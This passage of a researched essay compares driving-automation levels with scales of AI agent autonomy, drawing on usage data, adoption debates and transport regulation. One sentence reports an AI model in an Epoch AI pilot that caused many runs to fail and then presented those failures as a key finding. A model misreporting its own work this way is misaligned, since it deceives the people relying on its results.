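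Coding tools fall at different levels even on a single scale. Feng and colleagues placed Microsoft Copilot at Level 1, GitHub's Copilot agent at Level 3 and Cognition's Devin at Level 4, based on the products as of June 2025. They put two research systems at Level 5: Voyager, which plays Minecraft, and The AI Scientist, which automates research. Yet Lassiter and Bent wrote in 2026 that fully autonomous agents were not yet in operation. Both can be true because "fully autonomous" may mean either that an agent runs without its user or that it can do everything alone.

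### What carries over from driving

Many agent scales keep the form of the driving levels. *A Survey of Data Agents* (2025), which covers agents that manage and analyse data, uses six levels with SAE's old names, such as "partial" and "conditional". It also describes "evolutionary leaps" between levels, which can lead readers to treat the levels as a sequence. The three-level medical scale of Zhu and colleagues draws on both driving and surgical robotics.

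The scales for AI agents have changed the meanings of the SAE levels more than their names. At Level 4 of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, a person still oversees the system in circumstances it can't handle, which is closer to SAE Level 3 than to SAE Level 4.

Level 2 means something different on the six-level scale that Mirsky proposed in 2025. An agent at that level can complete well-defined parts of a job but cannot reliably tell when a task is beyond its abilities, and the definition does not require anyone to supervise it. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) examined agents that could send email, run commands and manage files, and placed them at this level. A rule written for Level 2 cars, which have a supervising driver, would therefore depend on a safeguard that these agents may not have.

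The SAE levels work as well as they do because driving is one bounded task, with parts the committee could list and ask who does each. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels refer to "the majority of tasks" and "all tasks", but nobody can list every task that an agent with a web browser might do. People might also disagree about whether fixing a bug counts as one task or 30.

Driving also has physical limits, since a car can hit only what is near it. A car can usually reduce the danger by stopping, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's customer records could leave them in a worse state. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel try to capture such differences by sorting environments into simulated, physical and "mediated", where people must carry out the effects. But an agent that sends a bank payment fits none of these well, since it affects the real world directly without touching anything physical.

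Agents are easier to supervise than cars in one respect. An agent that needs a decision can often wait until morning, whereas a car keeps moving while its driver prepares to take over. But having more time doesn't guarantee that users will pay attention. Feng and colleagues warn that users may approve actions without really checking them, and Bainbridge described a similar lapse among plant operators.

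Their scale also has a complication that driving lacks, because the "user" can be another AI agent. An agent that asks another agent to approve each of its actions could count as having low autonomy even though no person is involved.

The biggest difference is how quickly an agent's tools and permissions can change. A carmaker sets a system's operational domain before selling it. A person might ask an agent to summarise some emails, then let it reply to them, then give it access to a bank account, within ten minutes. If the agent asks before each action, its level on Feng and colleagues' scale stays the same, but a mistaken approval could do far more harm. Feng and colleagues recognise part of this problem and say any certificate of an agent's level would need renewing when the agent gets new tools.

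*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* deals with the problem by keeping Feng and colleagues' scale for oversight and adding five levels of "agency" for what an agent can reach. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for assessing agents that organisations build in-house, also adopts Feng and colleagues' scale and calls for stricter controls at higher levels.

Another possible remedy is to assign levels more narrowly, as J3016 does by giving a level to each feature instead of the whole car. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes a separate level for each of an agent's skills. An agent might then draft contracts with little supervision but need approval for every payment. It would move up a level in a skill only if it had performed well at that skill and a person had authorised the change, and it would move down automatically if its work got worse.

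## How AI agents are used, compared with the scales

People who use coding agents grant and withdraw autonomy less formally than *Digital Apprentice* proposes. They change a setting to give an agent more freedom and press a key to take it back.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives detailed figures on this behaviour from two sets of data. Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own coding agent. On its public API, which other companies use to build Claude into their products, it could see only individual tool calls, such as running a command or sending a message, and it sampled 998,481 of them. Its researchers could not read the conversations for privacy reasons, so they had Claude classify them, for example by whether a person seemed to be involved. In checks, Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. The figures also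 cover only Anthropic's models, and only the period from late 2025 to early 2026.

### How long agents run alone

Anthropic defined a turn as the time from when Claude Code starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, about 60 times the median.

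If capability sets a ceiling on autonomy, as Morris and colleagues propose, and people always used agents up to that ceiling, the longest turns should have jumped whenever Anthropic released a better model. Instead, they rose smoothly, then became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic's possible explanations for the decline concern users rather than models. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, and people may have returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined tasks at work.

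Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It also cites an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Comparing that figure with the 45 minutes is weak evidence, as Anthropic partly concedes, because METR's figure is the time a human would need, while the 45 minutes is how long the agent ran. A fast agent might do five hours of human work in 20 minutes. The smooth growth is better evidence, although improvements to the product could have contributed to it.

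### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Claude Code originally asked for permission before each action unless the user told it not to. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, that share was over 40%.

Users tend to allow more autonomy as they gain experience, as expected if the levels are read as a sequence. But they don't start at the lowest level, since newcomers skipped the approvals in a fifth of their sessions. Experienced users still kept some approvals in more than half of theirs.

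Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. The two trends point in opposite directions on Feng and colleagues' scale, because a user who lets the agent act without approving each step resembles an observer (Level 5), while one who often interrupts to redirect it is closer to a collaborator (Level 2).

Anthropic's explanation is that people stop checking each step and start watching for trouble. This is plausible but generous, because only 32% of interruptions were to supply missing context or corrections, and another 17% were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons, they supply context or corrections in about 3% of turns. They may also be giving Claude harder tasks, which need more correction.

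Approval rates are not very informative either. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approved 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so a careful user might approve a similar share. The rate also doesn't measure whether users refused the right requests.

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode, which lets most steps proceed without asking the user for approval, the default on several of its plans. It reported that auto mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure it tested. It also reported that business customers who adopted auto mode completed about 25% more code changes, though teams that adopt a new mode early may be more productive anyway. The update raised the starting level of autonomy for a large group of users without requiring any change in the model's capabilities, so a forecaster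 who tracked only capability would have missed it.

The agent also limits its own autonomy by stopping to ask questions, which it did more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its reasons for stopping fit two of Feng and colleagues' levels fairly well. In 48% of stops, it asked the user to choose between approaches or clarify a request, which makes the user a consultant. In 23%, it needed approval or a missing password or other access, which makes the user an approver.

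People supervised difficult work less closely. On the public API, a person seemed to be involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks but 67% for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step is impractical when there are hundreds. Carmakers did the reverse with Level 3, confining it to easy traffic and returning control to the driver when conditions got harder.

Anthropic's follow-up study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), examined who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. This fits Level 2, where the user and agent share the work, better than Level 3, where the agent does most of the planning. However, the Level 2 term "collaborator"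 suggests a more even split than the one Anthropic found, in which the person is mostly a manager.

The agent's autonomy also depended on the user's expertise. The agent took about five actions per instruction from a novice and about 12 per instruction from an expert. Much of that difference came from the kinds of work experts do. When Anthropic controlled for the type and value of the task, the user's occupation and the model, each of the four steps from novice to expert increased the number of actions by 9%, or about 40% in total.

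### One morning, five levels

Suppose a developer at an online shop spends a morning using one coding agent to fix a bug in the shop's refund process. The agent uses the same model throughout.

| Time | What happens | Level and user's role |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 to 9:20 | She tells the agent which files to open and asks it to explain them | 1, operator |
| 9:20 to 10:00 | They plan the repair together, and she writes part of the code herself | 2, collaborator |
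| 10:00 to 10:30 | The agent takes over the planning and writes the rest, but asks how the shop prefers to round refunds | 3, consultant |
| 10:30 to 10:40 | It asks to change the live customer database, and she approves | 4, approver |
| 10:40 to 13:40 | It rewrites old tests in a separate copy of the software while she is in meetings, and she reads the log afterwards | 5, observer |

The morning's level depends on whether one counts the agent's time, her time or the risk. The agent spent 64% of the morning at Level 5, with her as an observer. She spent only 100 minutes working with it, and 60 of those were at Levels 1 and 2. The most dangerous action, changing the database, happened at Level 4, while during the three unsupervised hours the agent could have damaged only a copy.

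The example is invented, but the products allow for all of these ways of working. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* lists separate Claude Code commands for planning, pursuing a goal and working in the background. OpenAI's Codex has a similar range, from local conversations to scheduled automations. A company that reports its agent's "level" would have to choose one way of working or average them. The average for the morning in the example is 4.0, which describes only the ten minutes she spent approving the database change.

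One could assign a level to each stretch of an agent's work, much as J3016 does for each feature, but somebody would have to mark where each stretch begins. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which combines Claude Code logs with GitHub data, sorts agents by turn length and human involvement and does not define autonomy. That seems sensible, because both can be measured without deciding what the user's role was.

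### What people use agents for

Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls on Anthropic's public API. Customer service, sales, finance and online retail each made up no more than a few per cent.

Counting tool calls exaggerates software's lead, because a coding agent may open and edit the same file dozens of times. If a coding job took ten times as many calls as any other job, and coding made up half of all calls, it would make up only about 9% of jobs. The mix of tasks also depends on a company's customers. Anthropic cites research by Yang and colleagues, which found that productivity and learning tasks were the most common among users of Perplexity, an AI search company. Neither calls nor jobs measure the share of firms in an industry that use agents.

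Pan and colleagues, whom Anthropic cites, surveyed people who build agents and found that agents in regular use tended to be simple and supervised by humans. This is a useful check on Anthropic's data because it does not depend on Claude's classifications.

Even within Claude Code, work has been moving away from repairing software. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent writing documents and analysing data rose from about 10% to 20%. Outside software, use grew fastest in management, sales and law. In sessions that produced code, people in other occupations achieved a result that Anthropic could verify 29% of the time, compared with 34% for software workers. Coding agents are therefore spreading partly because accountants and lawyers have started to write programs, which a forecaster watching for "legal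 agents" could easily overlook.

Anthropic had Claude score actions on the public API from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. These are the results for six groups of actions.

| Action | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Checking that a computer system is working | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Trading cryptocurrency | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Releasing bug fixes to live web applications | 4.8 | 3.6 |
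| Showing a patient's medical records | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |

In these groups, people gave agents the most freedom where mistakes would do little harm. Exceptions included planting hidden code to steal passwords to other systems, which scored 8.0 for autonomy and 6.0 for risk, but Anthropic believes many of those were security tests. The cryptocurrency trades may also have been simulations. Claude's scores are useful only for comparing one action with another.

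About 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as limited permissions. Only 0.8% of actions seemed irreversible; Anthropic's example was sending an email to a customer.

Agents for consumers may raise that last figure. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI had opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send emails and buy things through whatever accounts the user connects, all without being asked. Some of these actions, such as emailing the user's employer, can't be undone, though users can return some unwanted purchases.

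The underlying skills are still unreliable. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI promotes for filling in online forms and organising calendars, scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took roughly 40 minutes per task. It was more accurate and much faster than its predecessor, but getting more than a quarter of tasks wrong is still too unreliable for a personal assistant. Someone might reasonably let such an agent compare prices on its own but insist on approving the purchase, which again puts one product at two levels.

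### Did the innovator arrive before the agent?

OpenAI's list puts agents at Level 3 and innovators at Level 4. By late 2026 there was strong evidence that AI could innovate, at least in mathematics. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in the field, with the help of internal Claude models. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reported that AIs, or people with a lot of help from them, had solved dozens of open problems in a few months.

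OpenAI published results on 372 open problems in a single day in October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. Each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems that mathematicians had failed to solve, and the model fully solved around 6% of them.

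Meanwhile, AI was falling short at ordinary office work. Epoch AI, a research group, tested models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as designing charts and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standard it expects of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average. All their outputs needed revision or were unusable. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was studying.

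In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the test in November with six newer models. None met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch AI's index of model capabilities.

A broader test had similar results. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* compares agents with paid freelancers on projects such as architecture, animation and web design. By July 2026 the best agent matched or beat the freelancer on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% when the test came out.

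One explanation is that a computer or a referee can check a proof, which makes it easier to train a model on mathematics and to discard its failed proofs. Nobody can check in the same way whether a chart is too cluttered. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between the two kinds of task. When they had leading agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

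Models also differ in what they are good at. According to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra leads in mathematics with 170 on Epoch AI's index, but its 164 for software engineering is below Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Under the dominance rule, neither model outranks the other, and a single ladder of stages cannot represent this difference.

Whether OpenAI's stages arrived out of order depends on how "agent" and "innovator" are defined. An "agent" could be any system that takes actions, or only one that can do ordinary work unsupervised to a professional standard. An "innovator" could be any system that produces new results, or only one that also decides which questions are worth asking.

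| | Innovator produces new results | Innovator sets its own research agenda |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent takes actions** | Agents came first | Agents have arrived, innovators have not |
| **Agent does ordinary work to a professional standard** | Innovators came first | Neither has arrived |

Only one of the four combinations reverses OpenAI's order, the one that pairs the stronger definition of an agent with the weaker definition of an innovator. That pairing is reasonable, since most people would expect an agent they hired to do the job properly, and proving a famous theorem sounds like innovation. But OpenAI could defend its order by choosing the weaker definition of an agent or the stronger definition of an innovator. Sébastien Bubeck, an AI researcher, gave some support for the second option when he told The Washington Post that "these models don't have broader agendas". Alpöge's work with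 Claude does not settle the question either, because a person took part.

The stages are therefore too vague for the mathematics results to refute them. OpenAI's leaders don't use consistent labels. While Brockman was talking about AGI, Jakub Pachocki called the same model, GPT-6 Astra, an automated research intern, according to Latent Space.

Altman's narrower claim, that reasoning would lead to agents fairly quickly, has held up better. The products that Feng and colleagues rated, including a coding agent at Level 4, came only nine months after the preview of o1. The claim was more useful than the five-stage list because it covered one step and gave a reason.

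### How quickly agents will spread

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think people and organisations will determine how fast that transformation happens. They give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. They don't treat such delays as permanent, and want researchers to ask whether trials could be faster. In an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, which spread at very different speeds, so the comparison alone isn't enough to predict when AI will transform society.

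Others expect agents to spread much faster than driverless cars did. In the strongest version of this view, which Kapoor and colleagues attribute to many heads of AI companies, superintelligent AI would remove the obstacles that slowed earlier technologies. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) contrast their position with AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid progress towards superintelligence, and argue that it is hard to find a middle ground between the two.

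AI agents could spread faster than self-driving cars even without superintelligence. Waymo has to obtain and equip every car it adds, while Anthropic doubled Claude Code's users within weeks and can change how the product behaves for all of them with an update. The share of GitHub projects that show signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. A business can also try an agent on one small task and cancel the subscription if it fails.

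GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's test of realistic work tasks, but Epoch AI noted that the economic impact remained small. Kapoor and colleagues would blame organisations for this. Epoch AI's explanation is that the test left out much of what makes real work difficult. If so, the agents weren't yet good enough to do that work.

The cost of checking an agent's work helps show how both could be right. Suppose an employee paid $60 an hour takes four hours to write a report, which costs $240. An agent drafts it for $20, but the employee needs three hours to find and fix the mistakes, so the firm saves only $40. If a better model cuts the checking to half an hour, the saving rises to $190. A slight improvement in the agent could therefore raise the saving almost fivefold, giving the firm much more reason to use it.

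Adoption for a particular task could therefore be slow for years and then sudden, and the timing would differ between tasks. Anthropic points out that software is comparatively easy to check, but checking legal or medical work may take nearly as much expertise as doing it. The model's price also matters. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Claude Fable 5.2 already costs too much to be worth using for many tasks, and they expect AI's economic effects to become more uneven.

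The two views differ most clearly on how soon firms will hand over a task once an agent can do it well enough. If capability is the main obstacle, they should do so quickly, but if organisations are the obstacle, there should be a long delay while they rewrite procedures, settle who is liable and retrain staff. Epoch AI's experience with basic charts fits the first view. Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one at the first attempt, so Epoch AI dropped the task from its test and partly automated it in its daily work. But a small research group that studies AI is about the easiest place for this to happen, and a basic chart is easy to check. It would be much better evidence for the first view if a hospital did the same with patients' records, or an insurer with claims.

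## Transport rules that attach duties to a level

For more than a decade, transport regulators have had to decide who is responsible for an automated system's mistakes. Several have done this by attaching duties to an autonomy level. A system at or above the chosen level needs a permit, a safety audit or a crash-reporting scheme, while a system below it faces fewer requirements or no new ones.

A lawmaker can attach duties to a level without believing that Level 3 will arrive before Level 4. But the duties give firms a reason to care which level their systems are classified at, and under J3016 that depends on what the manufacturer says it designed the system to do.

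### California's definition

California's 2012 law covers technology that can drive a car without a person physically controlling or monitoring it, but not adaptive cruise control, lane keeping or similar aids. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles equates the covered cars with SAE Levels 3 to 5. According to *Automated Driving Roles*, a glossary that compares legal roles across countries, manufacturers need separate permits to test these cars with a driver, to test them without one and to offer them to the public. They need none of these permits for a supervised driving system.

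Uber challenged that definition on 14 December 2016, when it began carrying passengers around San Francisco in self-driving Volvos with an employee at the wheel. It had no testing permit, although a permit cost only $150 and 20 other companies had one. Uber argued that its cars could not drive without a person monitoring them, so they were legally no more autonomous than a Tesla on Autopilot. A week later the DMV revoked the registrations of all 16 cars. Uber moved them to Arizona, which required no permit, and got a California permit the following March.

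The wording of the law partly supported Uber's position, since its cars did need monitoring. But every prototype needs monitoring, so Uber's reading would have exempted each car from the testing rules until it no longer needed testing. The DMV had to consider what Uber was trying to build, as the SAE committee does. That approach solves the problem of prototypes but makes the regulator depend on the company's account of its intentions.

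One of Uber's Arizona cars later killed a pedestrian in Tempe. California's rules might not have prevented the crash, because they also allowed a single test driver.

Tesla's case was harder because Tesla was selling its software to the public. In late 2020 its lawyers told the DMV that a feature for driving on city streets was Level 2 and would remain so in its final release. In January 2021 Elon Musk told investors he was highly confident that the car would drive itself more reliably than a person that year. The DMV accepted the lawyers' classification. A year later, after customers had posted videos of dangerous driving, the DMV said it was reconsidering, but it never required a permit for the feature.

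The California DMV accused Tesla of misleading advertising in July 2022. In December 2025 it accepted a judge's finding against the company and threatened to suspend its licence to sell cars in the state, which Tesla avoided by changing its wording. The case took more than three years and concerned what Tesla called its software, not how the software drove. Waymo, by contrast, needs a permit, so the DMV could bar its cars from freeways when it judged them dangerous. The level therefore determined how much power the regulator had, as well as how much paperwork the company did.

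### Two sets of crash reports

The US federal government requires crash reports for both Level 2 systems and automated driving systems (Level 3 and above), but it requires companies to report more crashes for the latter. Under the June 2025 version of an order from NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, a company must report a crash involving a Level 2 system if someone dies or goes to hospital, the car hits a pedestrian or cyclist, or an airbag inflates. For an automated driving system, it must also report crashes that leave a vehicle needing a tow or cause more than $1,000 of damage. A crash that dents a parked car will therefore probably appear in the federal data if a Waymo caused it, but not if a supervised Tesla did.

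Raw counts from these reports can therefore make driverless cars look worse than supervised ones. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, asked NHTSA to collect the missing mileage too. It also wanted companies to report whether the car had left its operational domain and whether remote staff were involved, neither of which can be determined from the car's level.

Under the order, a Level 2 crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so a system switching itself off just before a collision doesn't exempt the crash from reporting.

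In 2026 NHTSA applied to renew the scheme for three years with lighter requirements. It kept separate categories for Level 2 and automated driving.

### Duties below the boundary

Other regulators have put substantial duties on Level 2 itself. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts a forum where governments from several continents write common vehicle rules. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers "driver control assistance systems", which help with both steering and speed. The text published by the European Union equates these with SAE Level 2 only in its introduction. The scope and definitions describe the systems by what they do, so SAE could renumber its levels without changing anyone's legal duties.

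Under Regulation 171, the car must check that the driver's hands are on the wheel, or eyes on the road, or both. It must warn a driver who stops paying attention and eventually stop the car. The manufacturer has to accept an audit of its documents, put the system through track and road tests, and monitor it in use. UNECE gives much the same reason as Bainbridge and Koopman, that people are likely to supervise a better system less closely. UNECE also concedes that the monitoring can't directly detect a driver whose mind has wandered.

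The same regulators wanted Level 2 systems to do more. In slides published by ITU (2021), the UN's telecommunications agency, they proposed allowing hands-off driving and manoeuvres that the car starts by itself. One slide labelled this "Still Level 2", on the condition that the driver stays permanently engaged. Adding capability below the boundary was therefore partly official policy, and not only a choice made by companies.

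China uses levels more directly than anyone else. Its mandatory standard for Levels 3 and 4, GB 44721-2026, appeared on 30 July 2026 and takes effect on 1 July 2027. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* describes a review of the manufacturer's safety organisation, an audit of its safety documents, and third-party tests. Before launching a model, carmakers must explain to regulators how the system works and what could go wrong, according to Yicai Global's *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving*. Most of these requirements apply to both levels. The clearest difference is that a Level 3 car must also monitor whether the driver is ready to take over.

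Even this standard does not follow the levels exactly. It leaves out automatic parking, although a car that parks itself with nobody inside is at Level 4. Such a car can need quite different tests from a Level 4 taxi that drives across a city. China's industry ministry published a separate draft for parking systems in October 2026, according to the guide *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026). Similarly, an amendment to the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, gives automated valet parking its own technical annex.

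China's mandatory standard for Level 2 systems takes effect six months earlier, on 1 January 2027. AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026) reports that the standard sets requirements for data recording and user training, and covers everything from single-lane assistance to systems that follow a navigation route.

### The incentive to stay just below

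If duties increase sharply at a certain level and the manufacturer declares the level, a firm can keep adding capabilities but avoid the heavier duties by still telling the driver to watch. Economists call such a jump a notch, and they often find people bunched just below one, such as just under the income at which a family would lose a benefit.

For a carmaker choosing between Level 2 and Level 3, crossing the boundary pays when

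extra revenue > extra engineering + extra liability + extra duties

In an invented example, a carmaker is deciding whether to sell 10,000 cars at Level 2 or Level 3. Buyers would pay $2,000 more per car to be allowed to look away, or $20 million in total. Engineering would cost $9 million, taking on liability from the driver would cost $5 million, and the permits, audits and reports required at Level 3 would cost $8 million. The firm would lose $2 million at Level 3, so it stays at Level 2. Without the permits, audits and reports it would gain $6 million, so in this case those duties keep it at Level 2. But if engineering cost $16 million, the firm would stay at Level 2 even without the duties. An observer can't tell these cases apart just by seeing a capable car sold at Level 2, because the difference is whether the firm would have moved to Level 3 under lighter rules.

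Uber is the closest case to a natural experiment. Within days, it put the same cars under two sets of rules, and it openly operated them as self-driving cars where it didn't need a permit. The permit fee was trivial, so Uber was mainly avoiding the duties to report crashes and to publish how often its drivers had to take over. This is good evidence that a boundary can change what a firm says about its product and where it operates.

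Tesla provides weaker evidence. Its taxi service began in Austin in June 2025 and later ran there without supervision. When it began offering rides in the San Francisco Bay Area that July, it put a human driver in each car and used a permit for ordinary chauffeured transport. It also held a California permit to test autonomous cars with a driver, but had reported no autonomous test miles there for several years. Tesla crossed the boundary first where the duties were lighter, as expected given the incentive. But Tesla also has its headquarters in Austin, and a company testing something dangerous might well start with a few cars in one familiar city.

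Tesla also had an innocent reason to label the cars it sells Level 2, since they needed supervision. Calling them Level 3 would have told customers that they could look away. A rule that pushed firms to overstate their systems' level would be worse than one that let them understate it.

The carmakers that gave up Level 3 are poor evidence that the rules give companies an incentive to stay below it. Mercedes had already obtained its approvals, so it had met much of the regulatory burden before it returned to Level 2. It did complain about certifying state by state, but it and others gave mostly commercial reasons for the change. Its Level 2 replacement works on far more roads, which is reason enough to sell it regardless of the rules.

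Waymo is evidence against the strongest version of the argument. It built its largest business under California's permits, although many other states required less. A company will accept the duties when removing the driver is valuable enough. The incentive to avoid them should matter most for products in which the extra automation adds little value, such as a private car that drives itself only in traffic jams.

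The record shows that the boundary affected Uber's choices and probably some of Tesla's. It does not show that duties caused the industry's general move towards capable Level 2 systems, because engineering and demand could have caused it on their own. Regulation 171 and the Chinese standard reduce the incentive to stay at Level 2 by narrowing the difference in duties between Level 2 and Level 3.

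### The UN's regulation on automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the UN forum adopted two parallel sets of rules for automated driving systems. Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals. A global technical regulation with the same technical content comes under a separate treaty, whose members include the United States and China, and each government decides how to put it into national law. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* notes that the framework does not cover assisted systems, so a system must still be classified as assisted or automated before anyone can tell whether the rules apply.

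Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December. UN News had expected it to take effect in about a month, but under the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), governments have six months from 30 July to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them object. The global technical regulation has no direct force in any country. Each government is expected to start its own process for adopting some or all of it, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

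The rules rely more on three requirements for manufacturers than on fixed tests with pass marks, according to session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced*. The manufacturer needs a safety management system, meaning an organised way of finding risks and making decisions, such as who may approve a software update. It also needs a safety case for the feature it wants to sell, and it must monitor the cars in use and report what goes wrong.

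A safety case for a robotaxi might include the claim that the car will not drive into closed roadworks. The manufacturer would divide this into smaller claims, for example that the car detects cones at night from far enough away to stop, and that it pulls over when the signs don't match its map. It would support each claim with evidence from simulations, a test track and public roads. An assessor can then challenge a particular claim, for example by asking how many of the simulated cones had fallen over. If cars in service start entering closed roads, monitoring shows that a claim was false, and the manufacturer has to find out why. This process should catch failures like Waymo's trouble with construction zones in California, and it doesn't depend on whether the car is at Level 3, 4 or 5.

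Consumer and industry groups have both criticized the process. Consumer Reports asked for independent checks, warning that in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, supported ratifying the rules but objected to regulating manufacturers' internal processes. It also complained that nobody has defined how to measure the required standard, a "competent and careful human driver", and that one reporting threshold could cover somebody who went to a pharmacy for a bandage.

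Both criticisms have some force. A safety case can deal with risks that no regulator thought of, but its value depends on who reviews it. The UN's system provides for approval authorities to examine the safety case before the car goes on sale, whereas NHTSA mostly acts afterwards. The same document could therefore be a serious test in Germany and a formality in the United States. China has kept more conventional testing. Under a draft road-traffic law published in August 2026, a manufacturer would have to have each automated vehicle tested for compliance with traffic rules before producing or importing it.

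### Where the levels survive in the UN rules

The UN started from the levels, with a 2019 framework document that set out safety principles for SAE Level 3 and above, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a guide from the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT. The finished rules replaced the levels with two types of feature: ADSF-1, which needs a "fallback user" who can take over when the car signals them to, and ADSF-2, which does not.

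These resemble Levels 3 and 4 but differ in two ways. First, a Level 3 system may rely on the person to respond, while an ADSF-1 car must bring itself to a safe state if the person fails to. A feature that qualifies as Level 3 under J3016 could therefore be illegal under the UN rules. Second, *Automated Driving Roles* points out that J3016 allows the fallback-ready person to be outside the car, while the UN rules require the fallback user to be inside it. A company could not meet that requirement with a remote employee.

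No separate type corresponds to Level 5. Every manufacturer has to describe the operational domain of its feature, and a manufacturer that included every road in that domain would have to write a very long description and prove a great deal.

The split between the two types affects practical details. If a police officer signals an ADSF-1 car to pull over, the car can hand control to its user, according to draft guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs. An ADSF-2 car may have no user to take over, so the manufacturer needs another method, such as remote intervention or letting the officer drive. A proposed amendment to the vehicle battery rules, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, changes how ADSF-2 vehicles transmit warnings, which makes sense because a dashboard light can't warn anyone if the driver's seat is empty.

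Governments were still working out how to check that a fallback user is ready. Under one proposal, the person might have to look at the mirrors, side windows, windscreen and instruments before taking over, and whether one glance was enough would depend on the type of feature and the situation. ADSF-1 keeps the hardest part of Level 3, because someone can look at the road for a moment without understanding what is happening on it.

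### Britain's test and its named parties

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 doesn't mention SAE levels. To pass its self-driving test, the manufacturer must have designed the vehicle so that a feature lets it travel autonomously, and the vehicle must be able to do so safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously if equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately in the driving.

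The capability requirement fixes one weakness of J3016, under which a system keeps its intended level however badly it performs. In Britain, a manufacturer could not get a poor system authorised just by designing it to be driverless. But the requirement does not stop firms from claiming too little to the regulator, as Uber and Tesla did, because a British firm could still stay outside the scheme by designing its system for a driver who supervises it. The Act's marketing offences matter more for those firms, because they make it illegal to present an unauthorised system in a way that could persuade people it drives itself.

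Once the government authorises a vehicle, the Act assigns responsibility by name. *Automated Driving Roles* lists the main parties.

| Party | Responsibility |
|---|---|
| Authorised self-driving entity | How the vehicle drives while the feature is on |
| User-in-charge | Being in the vehicle and able to take control; largely protected from prosecution for how the vehicle drives itself |
| Licensed operator | Dealing with problems on journeys that have no user-in-charge |
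| Insurer | Paying people injured when an insured vehicle causes a crash while driving itself |

If a car runs a red light while driving itself, the authorities pursue the self-driving entity rather than the person in the front seat. They can fine it or withdraw the vehicle's authorisation. The rules in some American states are less complete. Florida and Texas treat the automated driving system as the operator, but software can't pay a fine, so Texas generally sends the ticket to the vehicle's owner or to the company with the commercial authorisation.

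The British approach distinguishes journeys with a user-in-charge from those without one, much as the UN distinguishes two types of feature, so it also keeps a second boundary. The government had not brought the full scheme into force by late 2026, so how well it works is still unknown.

### Ships

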